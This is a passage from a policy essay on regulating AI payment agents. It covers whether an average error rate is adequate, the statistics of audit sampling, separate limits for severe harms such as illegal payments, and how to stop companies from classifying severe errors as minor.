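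The duty to stop should also apply when information is missing. If the agent has been making about ten errors a week, independently of one another, the chance of a week with none is about one in 24,000. A broken reporting system is a more likely explanation, so the company should test that system before letting the agent continue. The rule should also specify what happens to the agent's work when it stops, because patients who need urgent treatment can't wait a day as unpaid invoices usually can.

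### The case for a simple average

A regulator might reasonably prefer a single number to eight clauses. Small companies could understand the rule, and an auditor could check compliance without seeing inside the model, which matters because outside reviewers may have limited access and resources, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. The rule would also still apply if the model changed, since it concerns results and not the technology.

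Checking the average takes fairly little work. If an auditor takes three minutes to recheck a payment, 3,000 randomly chosen payments take 150 hours, and finding no errors would support a claim that the error rate is within a 0.1% limit. But requiring a sample with no errors would fail many companies whose agents meet the limit. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.01% would pass only 74%. A fairer audit would check more payments and allow a few errors.

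A common number could also help customers compare companies, but only if the companies count the same things and their agents do similar work. An agent that pays only regular suppliers will probably make fewer errors than one that pays many new ones, even if both use the same model.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed measures and uniform limits can't work across everything the AI Act covers, because the uses and their possible harms differ too much. Their argument is weaker for a rule about a single use. For example, a regulator of payments agents could define errors the same way for every company but set different limits for a small shop and a hospital.

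A simple average with a fixed unit of counting and an independent audit may be enough when losses are small and recoverable. The other clauses become worthwhile as the possible harm from a burst of errors increases.

### Banning averages for severe harms

An overall error rate shouldn't count as evidence that severe harm is rare, because it doesn't limit the share of errors that are severe. Article 9 of the EU AI Act already requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, so a provider can't use a low overall risk to justify an unacceptable risk from one hazard.

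A separate limit on the average rate of severe errors would be better, but a regulator couldn't check a strict limit in time. Suppose the limit were one illegal payment per million invoices. A full year without an illegal payment would support a limit of only about one in 175,000. If the agent failed, the regulator would learn of it only after the harm had happened.

A regulator can ban the overall average error rate as evidence of safety and still set numerical limits for particular dangers, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. This answers the objection that, because every safeguard can fail, a regulator who rejects all probabilities would have to reject every system.

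The second objection is that a ban might keep out an agent that is safer than the people it would replace. If clerks make two illegal payments a year and the agent would make one, banning the agent leads to one extra illegal payment a year. This is a good reason to compare agents with people, but the comparison should count illegal payments, not all errors. With so few cases, it would take many years of records to show that the agent was better. A company that wants approval sooner would have to show that a separate safeguard, such as the sanctions check, stops the agent's mistakes.

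A ban also gives companies a reason to classify severe errors as minor. The regulator should define the classes by facts an auditor can check, such as whether the recipient was on the sanctions list, instead of by the company's estimate of the damage. Companies should also have to report every illegal payment that the safeguard blocked. If the number of blocked payments rises, safety depends more heavily on the safeguard, and the regulator can investigate before an illegal payment gets through.
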